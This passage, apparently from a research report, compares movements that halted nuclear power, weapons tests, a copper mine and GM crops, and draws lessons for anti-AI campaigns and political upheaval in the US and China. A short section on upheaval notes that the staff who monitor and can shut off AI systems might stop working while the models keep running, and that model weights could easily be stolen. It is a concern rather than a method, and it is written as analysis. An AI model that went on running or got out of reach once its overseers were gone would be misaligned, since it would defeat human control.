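| Belgium | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0% |
| France | 8 | 0 | 1 | −14 | 0% |

Kolb measured how closely each factor was linked to success, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly. Conflict among politicians had the strongest link, at 0.63, followed by public opinion at 0.57. The correlation for the strength of the movement was only 0.34, which could be chance with so few countries. Dependence on imported energy had no link with success.

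Whether a movement wanted to prevent nuclear power or abandon it mattered about as much as conflict among politicians. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had no nuclear power when their movements began, and none adopted it. Preventing a technology is easier than abandoning it because nobody has invested in it yet. When Kolb removed these four countries, open institutions became important too, and their correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.51. A government that already has reactors will defend them, so opponents need courts, regional governments and other veto points to obstruct it.

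Kolb describes two main routes to success. In the first, the public is hostile and politicians are divided. Politicians may then give way before voters punish them. In Denmark, Prime Minister Anker Jørgensen learned from polls in August 1976 how many people opposed nuclear power, and declared that it could be introduced only with broad public support. Voters may also replace the government. In Spain, the Socialists won the 1982 election, declared a moratorium and stopped construction of five plants. In the second route, open institutions let a movement obstruct and delay nuclear projects, as in West Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

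These results deserve some caution, partly because Kolb assigned many of the scores himself. His top score for conflict among politicians requires a major party to oppose nuclear power, and cancellations are to be expected once such a party governs. He also attributes prevented reactors to the movement, though American utilities cancelled many because demand had slowed. But the comparison between France and West Germany does not depend on the statistics. The two movements were equally strong but faced very different politicians and courts, and only the West German one did much to hold back nuclear power.

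### Opportunity or grievance

Kolb treats public hostility as a cause of success, while Koopmans and Duyvendak think it is mostly a result. They were testing the common belief that people mobilise when something bad happens to them, and Chernobyl was a good test because it affected many countries at once.

After Chernobyl, the number of protests reported in one national newspaper per country surged in West Germany, rose modestly in Switzerland and hardly changed in France or the Netherlands. On the German side of one Rhine bridge, the authorities banned children from playing on the grass, while officials on the French side declared the local lettuces harmless. The German movement was already campaigning against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and had drawn 80,000 people there less than a month before the accident. It had an organisation, a target and politicians who were starting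 to agree with it. In the Netherlands, where an election was due, the government immediately postponed a decision on new reactors, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

Grievances mattered more than this suggests. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that exposure to fallout hardly differed between countries in the first weeks, but they also cite figures showing that Austria, Finland and Italy received the highest average doses over the first year. Within two years, Austria gave up its last plans for the Zwentendorf nuclear plant and Italy voted against nuclear power. Even so, the contrast between West Germany and France is much too large for differences in radiation to explain.

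In opinion polls between 1978 and 1987, Koopmans and Duyvendak also found that opposition to nuclear power grew in countries where the movement had blocked reactors, such as Denmark, and shrank in France and Belgium, where it had failed. They infer that people who see no way of stopping something tend to decide that it isn't a problem. Kolb would reply that Danish politicians had seen hostile polls before they gave way. The surveys can't show which came first, because they begin two years after Jørgensen backed down. Kitschelt also noted that both sides shaped and selected polls to suit themselves. Public opinion and the movement's success probably influenced each other.

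For AI, the argument implies that small victories over data centres could make people more hostile to the technology, while years of unstoppable progress could lead them to accept it. It also implies that an AI disaster would help a movement most in countries where it was already campaigning against something specific. A government that quickly announced a pause and a review, as the Dutch one did, might greatly weaken the protest.

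Anti-nuclear protests drew the most people where movements had partly succeeded. From 1975 to 1989, about 26,000 people per million took part in West Germany and 24,000 in Switzerland. The figure was 15,000 in the Netherlands, where the movement soon won most of what it wanted, and 9,000 in France. High turnout is therefore a poor sign of how close a movement is to winning.

### Kolb's conditions and AI

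Kolb's first condition, a goal the elite can accept without losing much, seems hard for opponents to meet in the United States and China. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and both governments treat it as a matter of national power. The European Union is more like Denmark in 1976. It has few developers near the frontier, the best known being Mistral in Paris, so it could renounce frontier training with little loss to itself and little effect on anyone else. Its one decisive asset is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Halting ASML's sales would affect every developer in the world, but the Dutch would be giving up their most valuable company.

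The wording of the demand can change how much it would cost companies. A ban on systems more capable than today's would let them keep selling their current products. But they have already paid for many of the chips meant for the next generation, so the closest match is the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, which its owners had paid for but not yet switched on.

Public opinion is most favourable to opponents in the United States, as November's exit poll on data centres suggested, and least favourable in China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of Dutch people. The Chinese sample consisted mostly of educated city-dwellers, and the survey is already old, but the gap is very large. Many people in the EU are wary of AI, but Kolb expects opinion to move governments only when voters care a lot about the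 issue and politicians disagree about it.

On Kolb's scale of conflict, where a major party's outright opposition scores 3, American politics probably rates a 2 on data centres and a 1 on training AI systems. Governors of both parties have turned against data centres, but neither party opposes frontier AI itself. Hardly any mainstream party in Europe does either, and the debate there is mostly about how to regulate AI while catching up with America. Disagreement inside the Chinese Communist Party is seldom public, so a scale built for competing parties cannot measure it. Any decision to stop in China would have to come from within the leadership.

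The biggest difference between AI and nuclear power is institutional. Kolb gives the United States 8 out of 12 for openness, which helped opponents of reactors because a reactor needs a licence. Training an AI system doesn't need one, so opponents must get a new law passed, and the same courts, committees and federal structure will help companies block it. This closely fits Kriesi's distinction, in which movements in weak states can often veto something but seldom get a new policy carried out.

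State referendums let American opponents bypass the legislature, with mixed results. In June 1976 Californians rejected strict limits on nuclear power by about two to one. But days before the vote the state legislature, hoping to head it off, had banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld that ban in 1983, and it is still in force. In 1989 Sacramento voters closed Rancho Seco, a working reactor owned by their public utility. AI companies have more money to defend themselves. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent more than $200 million to win a single California vote on their drivers' employment status.

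In the EU, a citizens' initiative with a million signatures obliges the European Commission to consider a proposal but not to act on it. In 2017 more than a million people asked for a ban on the weedkiller glyphosate, and the Commission refused.

China has no such procedures, but local officials there sometimes give in to protesters to avoid unrest. In 2013 the city of Jiangmen cancelled a $6 billion uranium-processing plant after about a thousand people marched against it. In 2016 Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear reprocessing site after several days of protest, but China went on building more reactors than any other country.

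### Bills in Congress

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, introduced a bill to stop construction of AI data centres across the United States. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers, workers from losing out and households from higher energy bills. The bill would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules.

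Under the moratorium, developers could no longer avoid a ban by moving to another state, and would find it harder to build abroad. But they could keep training on the computers they already have, as they could under the state pauses. The moratorium could also last a very long time, because any senator who wanted to keep it could oppose the laws that would end it. Some Democrats objected from the start that it would give China the lead.

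In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers of the largest AI systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing. A company that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would not stop training, but it would give the federal government a veto point over frontier AI, like the one that opponents of nuclear reactors had from the beginning. A later Congress could extend it from release to training.

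Both bills expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Democrats' victory in November improves the chances of hearings and perhaps a committee vote, but it does not make a halt likely before 2029. Donald Trump, who has ordered officials to speed up permits for data centres, can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Many Democrats would rather get cheaper electricity and union jobs from data centres than have no data centres.

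Congress has stopped a large project before, when the Senate cut off funding for the Boeing 2707 in 1971. But that aircraft depended on public money, so its opponents only had to block the next payment. Private investors fund frontier AI, so training continues if Congress does nothing.

Opponents have a better chance of stopping Congress from overruling the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Republican governors and child-safety groups had joined Democrats in opposing it. A Congress with more Democrats should be even less likely to pass such a ban, which would protect the moratoriums in New York and Oregon and any that new governors impose.

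A US halt would probably need a major party to adopt it before a presidential election, and the next one is in November 2028. Germany's SPD turned against nuclear power in 1986, while in opposition, and agreed to a phase-out fourteen years later, when it was in government.

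## Revolutions and national uprisings

When a popular movement brings down a government, its large technical projects tend to lose the ruler or ministry that wanted and funded them. They also tend to lose their foreign contractors and lenders, who leave because nobody is paying them or because their staff are in danger. Some new rulers abandon the projects they inherit, but about as many restart them, often years later and in a different form.

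### Iran's reactors after 1979

In 1974 the Shah of Iran announced a target of 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power, to free oil and gas for export. Kraftwerk Union, a Siemens subsidiary, began building two large reactors near Bushehr in 1975. The wider programme was already faltering before the revolution. *The price of Iran's nuclear prestige*, an essay by the historian Ali Ansari (Engelsberg Ideas), describes a plan for Iran to invest $20 billion in Britain's nuclear industry in return for 20 reactors. The talks stalled in mid-1978, partly because British officials worried about nuclear weapons and Iran's long-term stability.

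The Shah fled in January 1979, after months of strikes and demonstrations. Work on the Bushehr nuclear plant stopped early that year, with one reactor largely complete and the other about half built, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. Iran had already spent about $2.8 billion.

The new rulers saw the programme as a costly Western imposition on a country with plenty of oil, and they also had practical objections. *Iran Nuke Odyssey 2* (Vaez and Sadjadpour) reports an estimate that Bushehr would cost $2,500 to $3,000 per kilowatt, against $300 for a gas-fired plant. The Three Mile Island accident had just happened, and Iran has frequent earthquakes. Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, said the unfinished buildings could serve as "silos to store wheat". The authorities jailed some of the nuclear scientists, and many others left the country.

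After militants seized the American embassy in November 1979, Western countries withheld machinery that Iran had already paid for. The French company Framatome had just started building two more reactors at Darkhovin when Iran cancelled them in April 1979. Framatome kept the components and used them in two reactors at Gravelines, France, which came online in 1985.

Iran's leaders reversed course in 1984 and decided to restart the country's nuclear programme. They had been at war with Iraq for four years, blackouts were frequent, and they had learned of an Iraqi nuclear programme. Ali Khamenei, then the president, got Khomeini's permission, and the government put the jailed scientists back to work. But Iraqi aircraft bombed the unfinished Bushehr nuclear plant seven times during the war, and Iran couldn't find a company to complete it. The United States objected to every candidate. Al-Monitor's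 *Bushehr Iran's only nuclear power plant* (2026) reports that the German government, fearing Iran would build a bomb, persuaded Siemens to stay out.

Russia signed a contract to finish the Bushehr plant in January 1995. Iran insisted on reusing what the Germans had left, so Russian engineers had to fit their own reactor into a German building. In early 2011, just before start-up, a pump from the 1970s failed and may have shed metal into the cooling system, so the operators had to take out all the fuel and clean it. The plant began supplying the grid that September. *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (Vaez and Sadjadpour 2013) puts its cost at almost $11 billion. It supplies about 2% of Iran's electricity.

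Two more reactors are under construction there. Work on them was continuing in August, despite the war that began in February, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026).

The pause also had an unintended consequence, as the programme that Iran later resumed was harder for outsiders to inspect than the one it had abandoned. Under the Shah, Iran had expected to get enriched uranium from Eurodif, a plant in France that it partly owned. The revolutionary government cancelled that arrangement, and when it asked for its share in 1991, France refused. By then Iran had bought centrifuge designs and parts from the network of A.Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's bomb programme, and was setting up its own enrichment in secret.

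### The Philippines after Marcos

President Ferdinand Marcos, ruling by martial law, announced a nuclear power station for the Bataan peninsula in July 1973, during an oil crisis. The American company Westinghouse finished it in 1984. It cost $2.1 billion, about twice the original estimate, according to the June 1986 Los Angeles Times article *$2.1 Billion Nuclear Plant, Never Used*. Marcos's last finance minister blamed the increase on rising interest rates and the safety rules that followed Three Mile Island.

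Opponents had a different explanation, pointing to commissions that Westinghouse had paid to Herminio Disini, an associate of Marcos. A Philippine court later ruled that $50.6 million of commission on the project was "ill-gotten", Vera Files reports. Opponents also pointed out that the site was near offshore earthquake faults and several extinct volcanoes.

The Nuclear Free Philippines Coalition formed in January 1981 under Lorenzo Tañada, a former senator and prominent opponent of Marcos. Its largest action was a three-day strike in Bataan in June 1985. About 33,000 people joined on the last day, in a province of fewer than 400,000, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Filipinos protest against Bataan Nuclear Power Plant and US military bases*. Campaigners say in the Inquirer's *How battle vs Bataan nuke plant was won* that the strike stopped the operators just before they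 could load the fuel. The dates are consistent with this, since Marcos stayed in power for eight more months and the fuel was never loaded. But a three-day strike by itself probably couldn't have delayed a finished plant for eight months.

Corazon Aquino promised during her presidential campaign not to open the Bataan nuclear plant. Marcos claimed victory in the February 1986 election, part of the army mutinied, and huge crowds in Manila protected the mutineers until he fled. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April, and four days later Aquino ordered the plant mothballed, according to the Inquirer's *Mothballed plant cost $2.3 billion*. Chernobyl made it much harder for her to go back on her promise. Her spokesman, Rene Saguisag, said that if the government went ahead with the plant "we would be lynched".

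Debt can't explain the decision either, because the government owed $350,000 a day in interest whether or not the plant ran. Some ministers wanted to refuse to repay the loans, but the finance minister and the central bank governor feared that lenders would punish the country. The government kept paying and made the last payment in April 2007, as The Financial Express' *Philippines pays off nuclear power plant after 30 yrs* (2007) reported.

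Three Westinghouse reactors similar to Bataan's, Kori 2 in South Korea, Angra 1 in Brazil and Krško in Yugoslavia, had all started up by 1985 and kept operating after Chernobyl. Their countries also went through upheavals. Brazil's generals gave up power in 1985, South Korea's military government conceded free presidential elections after mass protests in 1987, and Yugoslavia broke up in 1991. Krško's operators shut it for a few days as a precaution while Slovenia fought for independence, then restarted it. The new governments probably kept these plants mainly because they were already supplying electricity, which Bataan never had. Bataan's opponents also had a promise from the incoming president, and the new leaders of the other three countries had made no comparable promise.

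Marcos's son, also called Ferdinand, became president in 2022. He declared a national energy emergency this year, and in July he said that nuclear power might help a country with the region's highest electricity prices, according to The Straits Times' *Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr says ‘perhaps time to revisit nuclear energy’* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Philippines advances plans for nuclear power as energy demand rises* (2026) reported that his government wants 1,200 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2032 and plans to award a first project by the end of 2027. The government is considering several sites. The old plant is still idle, and Cepeda found in *Ghosts of Bataan* (2026) that some of its machinery was still in the original plastic.

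### The test site in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) counts 456 nuclear tests there over the next forty years. In February 1989, Geiger counters at a nearby military settlement detected radioactive gas released by two underground tests. Meduza's *Long live the test ban* (2024) notes that by then Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness had made it easier to discuss military matters in public.

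The poet Olzhas Suleimenov read a statement against nuclear testing on Kazakh television on 26 February and invited people to the Writers' Union, according to Nevada-Semipalatinsk's *Chronology of the Movement*. The hall held about 400, and thousands came. They founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named partly after the American test site. The authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. After a test on 19 October, the movement threatened a strike by all of Kazakhstan's major enterprises if there was another. No more tests took place in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union carried out its last test a year later on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago.

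In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. Eight days after the coup collapsed, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site (Pannier 2001). Kassenova, a political scientist from Kazakhstan, calls the closure unilateral, since Nazarbayev's government no longer waited for Moscow.

People in Kazakhstan disagree about who deserves the credit for ending nuclear tests there. An interviewee in Qalam's *Kazakhstan Is Still Paying the Price for Nuclear Tests* says the tests ended in 1989 because public pressure had made them politically untenable. Vlast's *Kazakhstan marks 36 years since the last nuclear test at the Polygon* stresses that the final decision came from above and was an easy political win for a new leader. Both can be right, because the movement stopped the explosions while the Soviet state was still standing,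 and the state's collapse then let Nazarbayev make the stop permanent. Gorbachev was also easier to pressure than his predecessors. He had already halted all Soviet tests for eighteen months from August 1985, hoping that the Americans would follow.

No government of independent Kazakhstan has had any reason to reopen the site. Weapons testing there had exposed the country's people to contamination for Moscow's benefit. They have been less hostile to nuclear technology that might benefit them, and in October 2024 about 70% of voters approved a new nuclear power station.

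### Armenia and Egypt

Armenia, another Soviet republic, had two reactors at Metsamor, about 30 km from the capital, Yerevan. Several thousand people marched there in 1987 against industrial pollution and the plant. In 1988 the marches grew into a national movement for union with Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of neighbouring Azerbaijan, and drew hundreds of thousands. On 7 December an earthquake in northern Armenia killed at least 25,000 people. The authorities shut both reactors in early 1989, although the earthquake hadn't damaged them.

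Armenia became independent in 1991, while at war over Karabakh. Azerbaijan and later Turkey closed their borders, and saboteurs repeatedly blew up the gas pipeline through Georgia. For several winters most homes had electricity for only an hour or two a day, and people cut down city trees for firewood. The president, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, had been a leader of the national movement. His government decided in 1993 to reopen the nuclear plant, and with Russian help its engineers restarted the newer reactor in November 1995. The European Union pressed Armenia for years to close it, but Armenia now intends to run it until 2036.

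In the early 1980s Egypt set aside land for a nuclear power station at El Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast. Residents said the state had taken their land without fair payment. President Hosni Mubarak's government was about to invite bids from builders when an uprising removed him in February 2011, and his successors postponed the decision. In January 2012 hundreds of residents stormed the site, fought the soldiers guarding it, knocked down walls and began to build houses.

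The occupation lasted more than a year and a half. The army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, and that autumn the residents handed the land back in return for promises of housing and compensation. In 2015 Egypt agreed to buy four reactors from Russia, with a Russian loan of $25 billion to cover most of the cost. Builders poured the first concrete in July 2022. The occupiers' grievance was about land, so the government could settle it by offering housing and money.

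### Panama's copper mine

Panama's uprising did not change the regime. Cobre Panamá, an open-pit copper mine run by the Canadian company First Quantum Minerals, produced 1% of the world's copper, according to Newsroom Panama's *Sources Say that the Panama Government will Recommend a Copper Mine Restart* (2026). On 20 October 2023 the national assembly approved a new contract that let the company mine for at least 20 more years, and President Laurentino Cortizo signed it the same day. People were angry about the environment, corruption and handing territory to a foreign company, a sensitive subject in a country that had waited most of a century to get its canal back.

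Tens of thousands marched. Teachers and builders went on strike, and protesters blocked the main highway for weeks. Fishermen in small boats blockaded the mine's port, cutting off coal for its power plant, and First Quantum had to suspend production. At least four people died during the protests. On 28 November the supreme court ruled unanimously that the contract was unconstitutional, and Cortizo announced that the mine would close. The court had struck down an earlier contract for the same mine, so the protesters had a strong legal case, but the ruling came unusually fast.

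Cortizo's successor, José Raúl Mulino, took office in July 2024. *Panama panel backs path to Cobre Panama restart* (Jamasmie, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that a committee of his ministers had recommended restarting the mine so that its earnings could pay for an orderly closure. Mulino opened formal talks with First Quantum on 16 November and set five conditions, according to *Panama Opens Talks on Copper Mine's Future* (Santos, 2026). A deal must also respect the court's ruling and end the pending arbitration cases, according to *Cobre Panamá volvería a producir* (Hernández, 2026). The company says it is willing to negotiate.

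The mine has been shut for three years. It could reopen under a different contract, perhaps as a partnership with the state, which might address the complaint about sovereignty but not the environmental damage.

### How much the upheaval itself did

Every one of these projects had other troubles as well.

| Project | Upheaval | What else pushed towards stopping | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
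| Bushehr, Iran | Revolution, 1979 | Cost, Three Mile Island, then war and foreign pressure | One reactor running, two under construction |
| Bataan, Philippines | Fall of Marcos, 1986 | Chernobyl, corruption, earthquake risk | Never operated |
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | Soviet collapse, 1989–1991 | Gorbachev's arms control policy | Closed |
| Metsamor, Armenia | National movement, 1988 | Earthquake, Chernobyl | One of two reactors running since 1995 |
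| El Dabaa, Egypt | Uprising, 2011 | Fukushima, land dispute | Four reactors under construction |
| Cobre Panamá | National protests, 2023 | Weak legal basis for the contract | Shut, with talks on reopening |

Political upheaval seems to have contributed least to the closure at Metsamor, where people had marched against the plant for more than a year without closing it and the authorities acted within weeks of the earthquake. It mattered most at Bataan and Semipalatinsk, because the new leaders had no commitment to the old projects and gained support by ending them.

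The Bushehr plant started up 32 years after work on it stopped, but Iran's new rulers chose only the first five years of that delay. After that they wanted the plant, but bombing, American pressure and engineering problems held it up. The revolution was still partly responsible, because the embassy seizure had turned Western suppliers against Iran. A regime that makes enemies can therefore go without a technology long after it decides it wants it.

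Governments revived the projects out of need. Iran and Armenia restarted theirs when they were at war and short of electricity, and the Philippines returned to nuclear power during an energy emergency. The closure at Semipalatinsk, where nobody local needed the tests, has lasted.

Six cases are too few for statistical analysis. The table also has the same selection problem as Harrison's, because it leaves out projects that continued without a pause, such as the reactor at Kori.

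### Revolutions that built bombs

The sociologist Theda Skocpol gives a reason to expect development to resume. Her *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) compares the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. In each, an old monarchy broke down under pressure from stronger foreign rivals while peasants revolted. Each ended with a more centralised state that had a larger bureaucracy and army and was better able to draw ordinary people into its plans. According to Skocpol, this happened because the new leaders needed a stronger state to defeat rivals at home and armies from abroad.

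After taking power, the Bolsheviks continued some unfinished projects. The engineer Genrikh Graftio had drawn up plans for a hydroelectric station on the Volkhov river before 1917, but the tsar's government never built it. Lenin's government took up the project, and the station opened in 1926. The secret police arrested Graftio during construction but released him after Lenin intervened, much as Iran later freed its nuclear scientists.

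The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb within four years of Stalin's order of August 1945 to make it the highest priority, using prison labour and stolen American designs. In China the Communists won power in 1949, decided to build a bomb in 1955 and tested one in October 1964. Soviet advisers helped until Moscow withdrew them in 1960. Iran's Bushehr reactor had stayed unfinished for years after losing its foreign contractor, but losing the advisers delayed the Chinese programme only a little, because Mao's government gave it the country's best scientists and whatever materials they asked for.

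Democracies without revolutions also built nuclear bombs, so a revolution isn't necessary, and Russia's bomb came 32 years after its revolution. The bomb programmes of revolutionary states are evidence only that overthrowing an elite doesn't make its replacements want a powerful technology any less. Iran fits this well. Its leaders gave up nuclear technology when they had no foreign war to fight and returned to it four years after Iraq invaded.

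In South Africa, by contrast, President F.W. de Klerk's government dismantled six finished nuclear weapons between 1989 and 1991, before it handed power to the black majority in 1994. De Klerk said the end of the Cold War had removed the need for them. Many historians suspect that the white government also didn't want its successor to inherit them.

### Close, seize or lose control

An upheaval on the scale of Iran's in 1979 is unlikely in the United States or China in the next few years. If one came, its effects on frontier AI would occur in a different order from its effects on a nuclear power station.

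Private investors provide most of the funding for frontier AI in the United States, and they would remain after a president fell. But investors avoid countries in turmoil, so they would probably stop funding new data centres, which need constant new investment. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, so a new government that quarrelled with its allies could lose its supply, as Iran did. If American companies cancelled their orders, the chips would go to buyers elsewhere, like the French reactors that ended up at Gravelines. A pause of several years would also leave the installed chips badly out of date.

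The finished models would survive all of this. A model with a trillion internal settings, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Guards and security staff who haven't been paid, or who support the other side, are a weak defence against theft. A stolen model could do much more harm than the radioactive sources stolen at El Dabaa, and it would be harder to recover than nuclear material. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium was left in a factory in eastern Kazakhstan. American teams flew it to Tennessee in 1994, and by 1995 Russia had taken back the last of the warheads in Kazakhstan. Nobody could do the same for a copied model, because its new owner could have made more copies.

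Campaigners who fear uncontrolled AI have a second reason to worry about a disorderly collapse. The people who monitor AI systems and can shut them off might stop coming to work while the computers kept running.

If new rulers did gain control of a working AI laboratory, they would be more tempted to keep it than to close it. The two reactors Khomeini inherited were years from producing anything, but a data centre full of working models could help a new government on its first day with tax records, propaganda, policing and work otherwise done by officials it didn't trust. The models would also make the new rulers less dependent on ordinary people's cooperation, and so less vulnerable to another uprising.

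The Supreme Court has overturned such a seizure before. President Truman took over the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court made him return them in June. A government newly brought to power by an upheaval might disobey the courts, or might already have replaced the judges.

Revolutionaries who seized the labs' buildings could still lose the researchers, many of whom were born abroad and could find work in another country. Iran spent years training replacements for the scientists who left. The new rulers could run the captured models with a small staff, but training better ones would be much harder. Frontier development in that country might therefore pause for several years, but the government would control the existing systems and have strong reason to use them against its opponents.

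A new government would be more likely to close AI laboratories if opposition to AI had been part of the uprising from the start. Tañada's coalition joined the wider movement against Marcos, and Corazon Aquino, who replaced him, had already promised to keep the plant shut. Iran's revolutionaries had made no such commitment and were free to change their minds. Close ties between AI companies and the fallen government would also make closure more likely, because closing the laboratories would be a way to break with that government.

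The Cultural Revolution suggests what an upheaval in China might do to AI development. After Mao began it in 1966, Red Guards attacked scientists and teachers, and universities held no normal entrance exams until 1977. Yet China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, at the height of the disorder. After a mob beat the rocket scientist Yao Tongbin to death in June 1968, Premier Zhou Enlai had officials draw up a list of weapons experts for special protection. Chinese leaders in a similar crisis would probably protect the AI work they considered vital to the army and leave the rest unprotected. Several of China's leading AI companies have also published their models for anyone to download, and no new government could take those back.

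## Employees, companies and investors who withdraw

A project's owners depend on customers, employees and investors, who usually care less about the project than the owners do and so may be easier for a movement to influence. They don't have to agree with the protesters, because a shop that drops a product to avoid a fuss hurts the manufacturer as much as one that drops it out of conviction.

### How Europe's shops dropped GM food

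GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, usually to help the plant survive insects or weedkiller. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996 and shipped some of the harvest to Europe mixed with ordinary soya and maize.

Europeans were already nervous about food. In March 1996 scientists linked a fatal brain disease in people to beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". British officials had said the beef was safe to eat. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but official assurances about GM crops sounded too much like those about beef, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. EU* (2005). Protests against soya from the American company Monsanto began in 1996. Wallace (2017), of the campaign group GeneWatch, describes direct action against shipments, home-made warning stickers on supermarket goods and leafleting outside stores.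 Harrison, who later studied the campaign in detail, found no GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people.

In February 1997 Austria banned a GM maize that the European Union had approved, and Luxembourg followed. The European Commission could have taken both to court but did nothing. Campaigners also learned to use the approval procedure, in which any member state could ask for more evidence about a new crop. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied sympathetic officials in countries such as Denmark and Greece with scientific papers and critical experts. By 1998 these requests had stalled the procedure.

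In March 1998 Iceland, a British supermarket chain, said it would remove genetically modified (GM) ingredients from its own-brand food. The EU stopped approving new GM products that October. In Britain the government and the industry agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until large field trials had tested their effects on wildlife.

Most other big European chains and food manufacturers followed Iceland in 1999. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. In June 1999, ministers from five countries, including France, which had recently supported the technology, refused to approve any new product until the EU had stricter rules. In the *Introduction* to their book on the dispute, Murphy and Levidow describe this as politicians trying to regain control after the shops had acted. Harrison gives the shops less credit, because national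 bans had begun a year before Iceland's announcement.

Investors turned against GM crops at about the same time. edie's *European bank warns against investing in GMOs* describes two reports from May 1999 in which Deutsche Bank told clients to sell shares in seed companies. The analyst thought the crops were safe and useful, but added that people could say the same of nuclear power. In July Deutsche Bank (1999) noted that Nestlé and Unilever had already banned GM ingredients, which helped create a premium for non-GM soya. Even DuPont, which supported GM crops, was promoting its non-GM beans.

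By late August Monsanto's shares had fallen 11% in six months while the market rose. Low crop prices were hurting seed companies too, so the campaign can't explain the whole fall. But according to a press report reposted by IATP, an American farm policy institute, Wall Street was convinced that the European protests had damaged Monsanto's prospects and was pressing for some kind of sell-off. In 2003 Monsanto put its European cereal-breeding stations up for sale, as GMWatch's *GM crops giant Monsanto pulls out of Europe* records.

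### Why the supermarkets gave way

Supermarkets had little to lose by dropping GM ingredients. Suppose a chain earns £30 a year from each customer, and replacing GM ingredients costs it £1.50 per customer. Replacing them pays if more than 5% of customers would otherwise shop elsewhere. Once a rival has gone GM-free, customers who object to GM food can switch to it, so each chain's announcement makes the next more likely.

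Western Europe's retail chains were also few and large, and they competed fiercely on quality, so they were sensitive to complaints and powerful enough to pass them on to suppliers. American retailers had less power over the companies that handled and processed food. Schurman's *Fighting "frankenfoods"* treats the industry's structure as a main reason the movement won in western Europe. The argument extends the concept of political opportunity structure from governments to companies.

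Buyers' fears also affected farming in other countries. Farmers outside the EU held back from planting GM crops in case European buyers refused them. China commercialised GM tobacco in 1992 but withdrew it within a few years because cigarette makers, especially American ones, thought smokers would object.

### How long the halt lasted

The European Commission next approved a GM food in May 2004, when it allowed imports of a sweetcorn for canning. The halt had lasted five years and seven months, counting from October 1998. The World Trade Organization, ruling on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found a moratorium only from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by the US Trade Representative's office. The WTO set up its panel in August 2003 and reviewed only the period up to then, so that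 date does not mark the end of the halt.

The halt on growing GM crops never really ended. The Commission approved one more plant, a potato called Amflora, in 2010. Its maker withdrew it, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013. Farmers in the EU can still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that Spain first planted in 1998. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, puts Spain's share of the EU's GM area at about 95%. Research also shrank. Mitchell (2003), in *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, reported that field trials had fallen by 87% since 1998.

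European farmers kept feeding imported GM soya to their animals throughout the halt, and EU law requires no label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. The halt was therefore strictest where shoppers could see it. The halt had little visible effect outside Europe. Deutsche Bank had warned that a forecast of more than 140 million acres of GM crops worldwide in 2001 was at risk, and by Mohorčich's figures farmers planted about 130 million. They planted more than three times that area in 2016.

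The EU has begun to loosen its rules. The European Commission lists a regulation adopted on 17 June 2026 that will apply from 17 July 2028. It covers plants whose own DNA has been edited at a chosen point, or that have been given genes from plants they could breed with. According to the Commission's *New genomic techniques*, the simpler of these plants will count as conventional once officials have verified them, while the more complex ones will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the regulation the most radical change to EU law on GM organisms in three decades. Crops with genes from unrelated species, which the protesters of 1996 opposed, stay under the old rules.

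Harrison probably gave protest so much credit for the moratorium because the crops were easy to give up. Shops had substitutes, and most of the benefits went to American farmers and seed companies. The campaign succeeded even though scientists generally agreed that the approved crops posed no food safety or environmental risk, so a movement doesn't need expert support if the people it targets can easily give up the product.

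### What carries over to AI

Harrison chose GM crops because, as with AI, powerful companies expected large profits from them and no disaster had shown the public what might go wrong. The GM history is based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians, and the lessons for AI are based on about ten more hours. The study dates from 2023, and some of its answers have since changed.

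| | GM crops in Europe, late 1990s | Harrison on AI, 2023 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies in power | Green parties in several governments | No governing party wanted a pause | Some governors, on data centres only |
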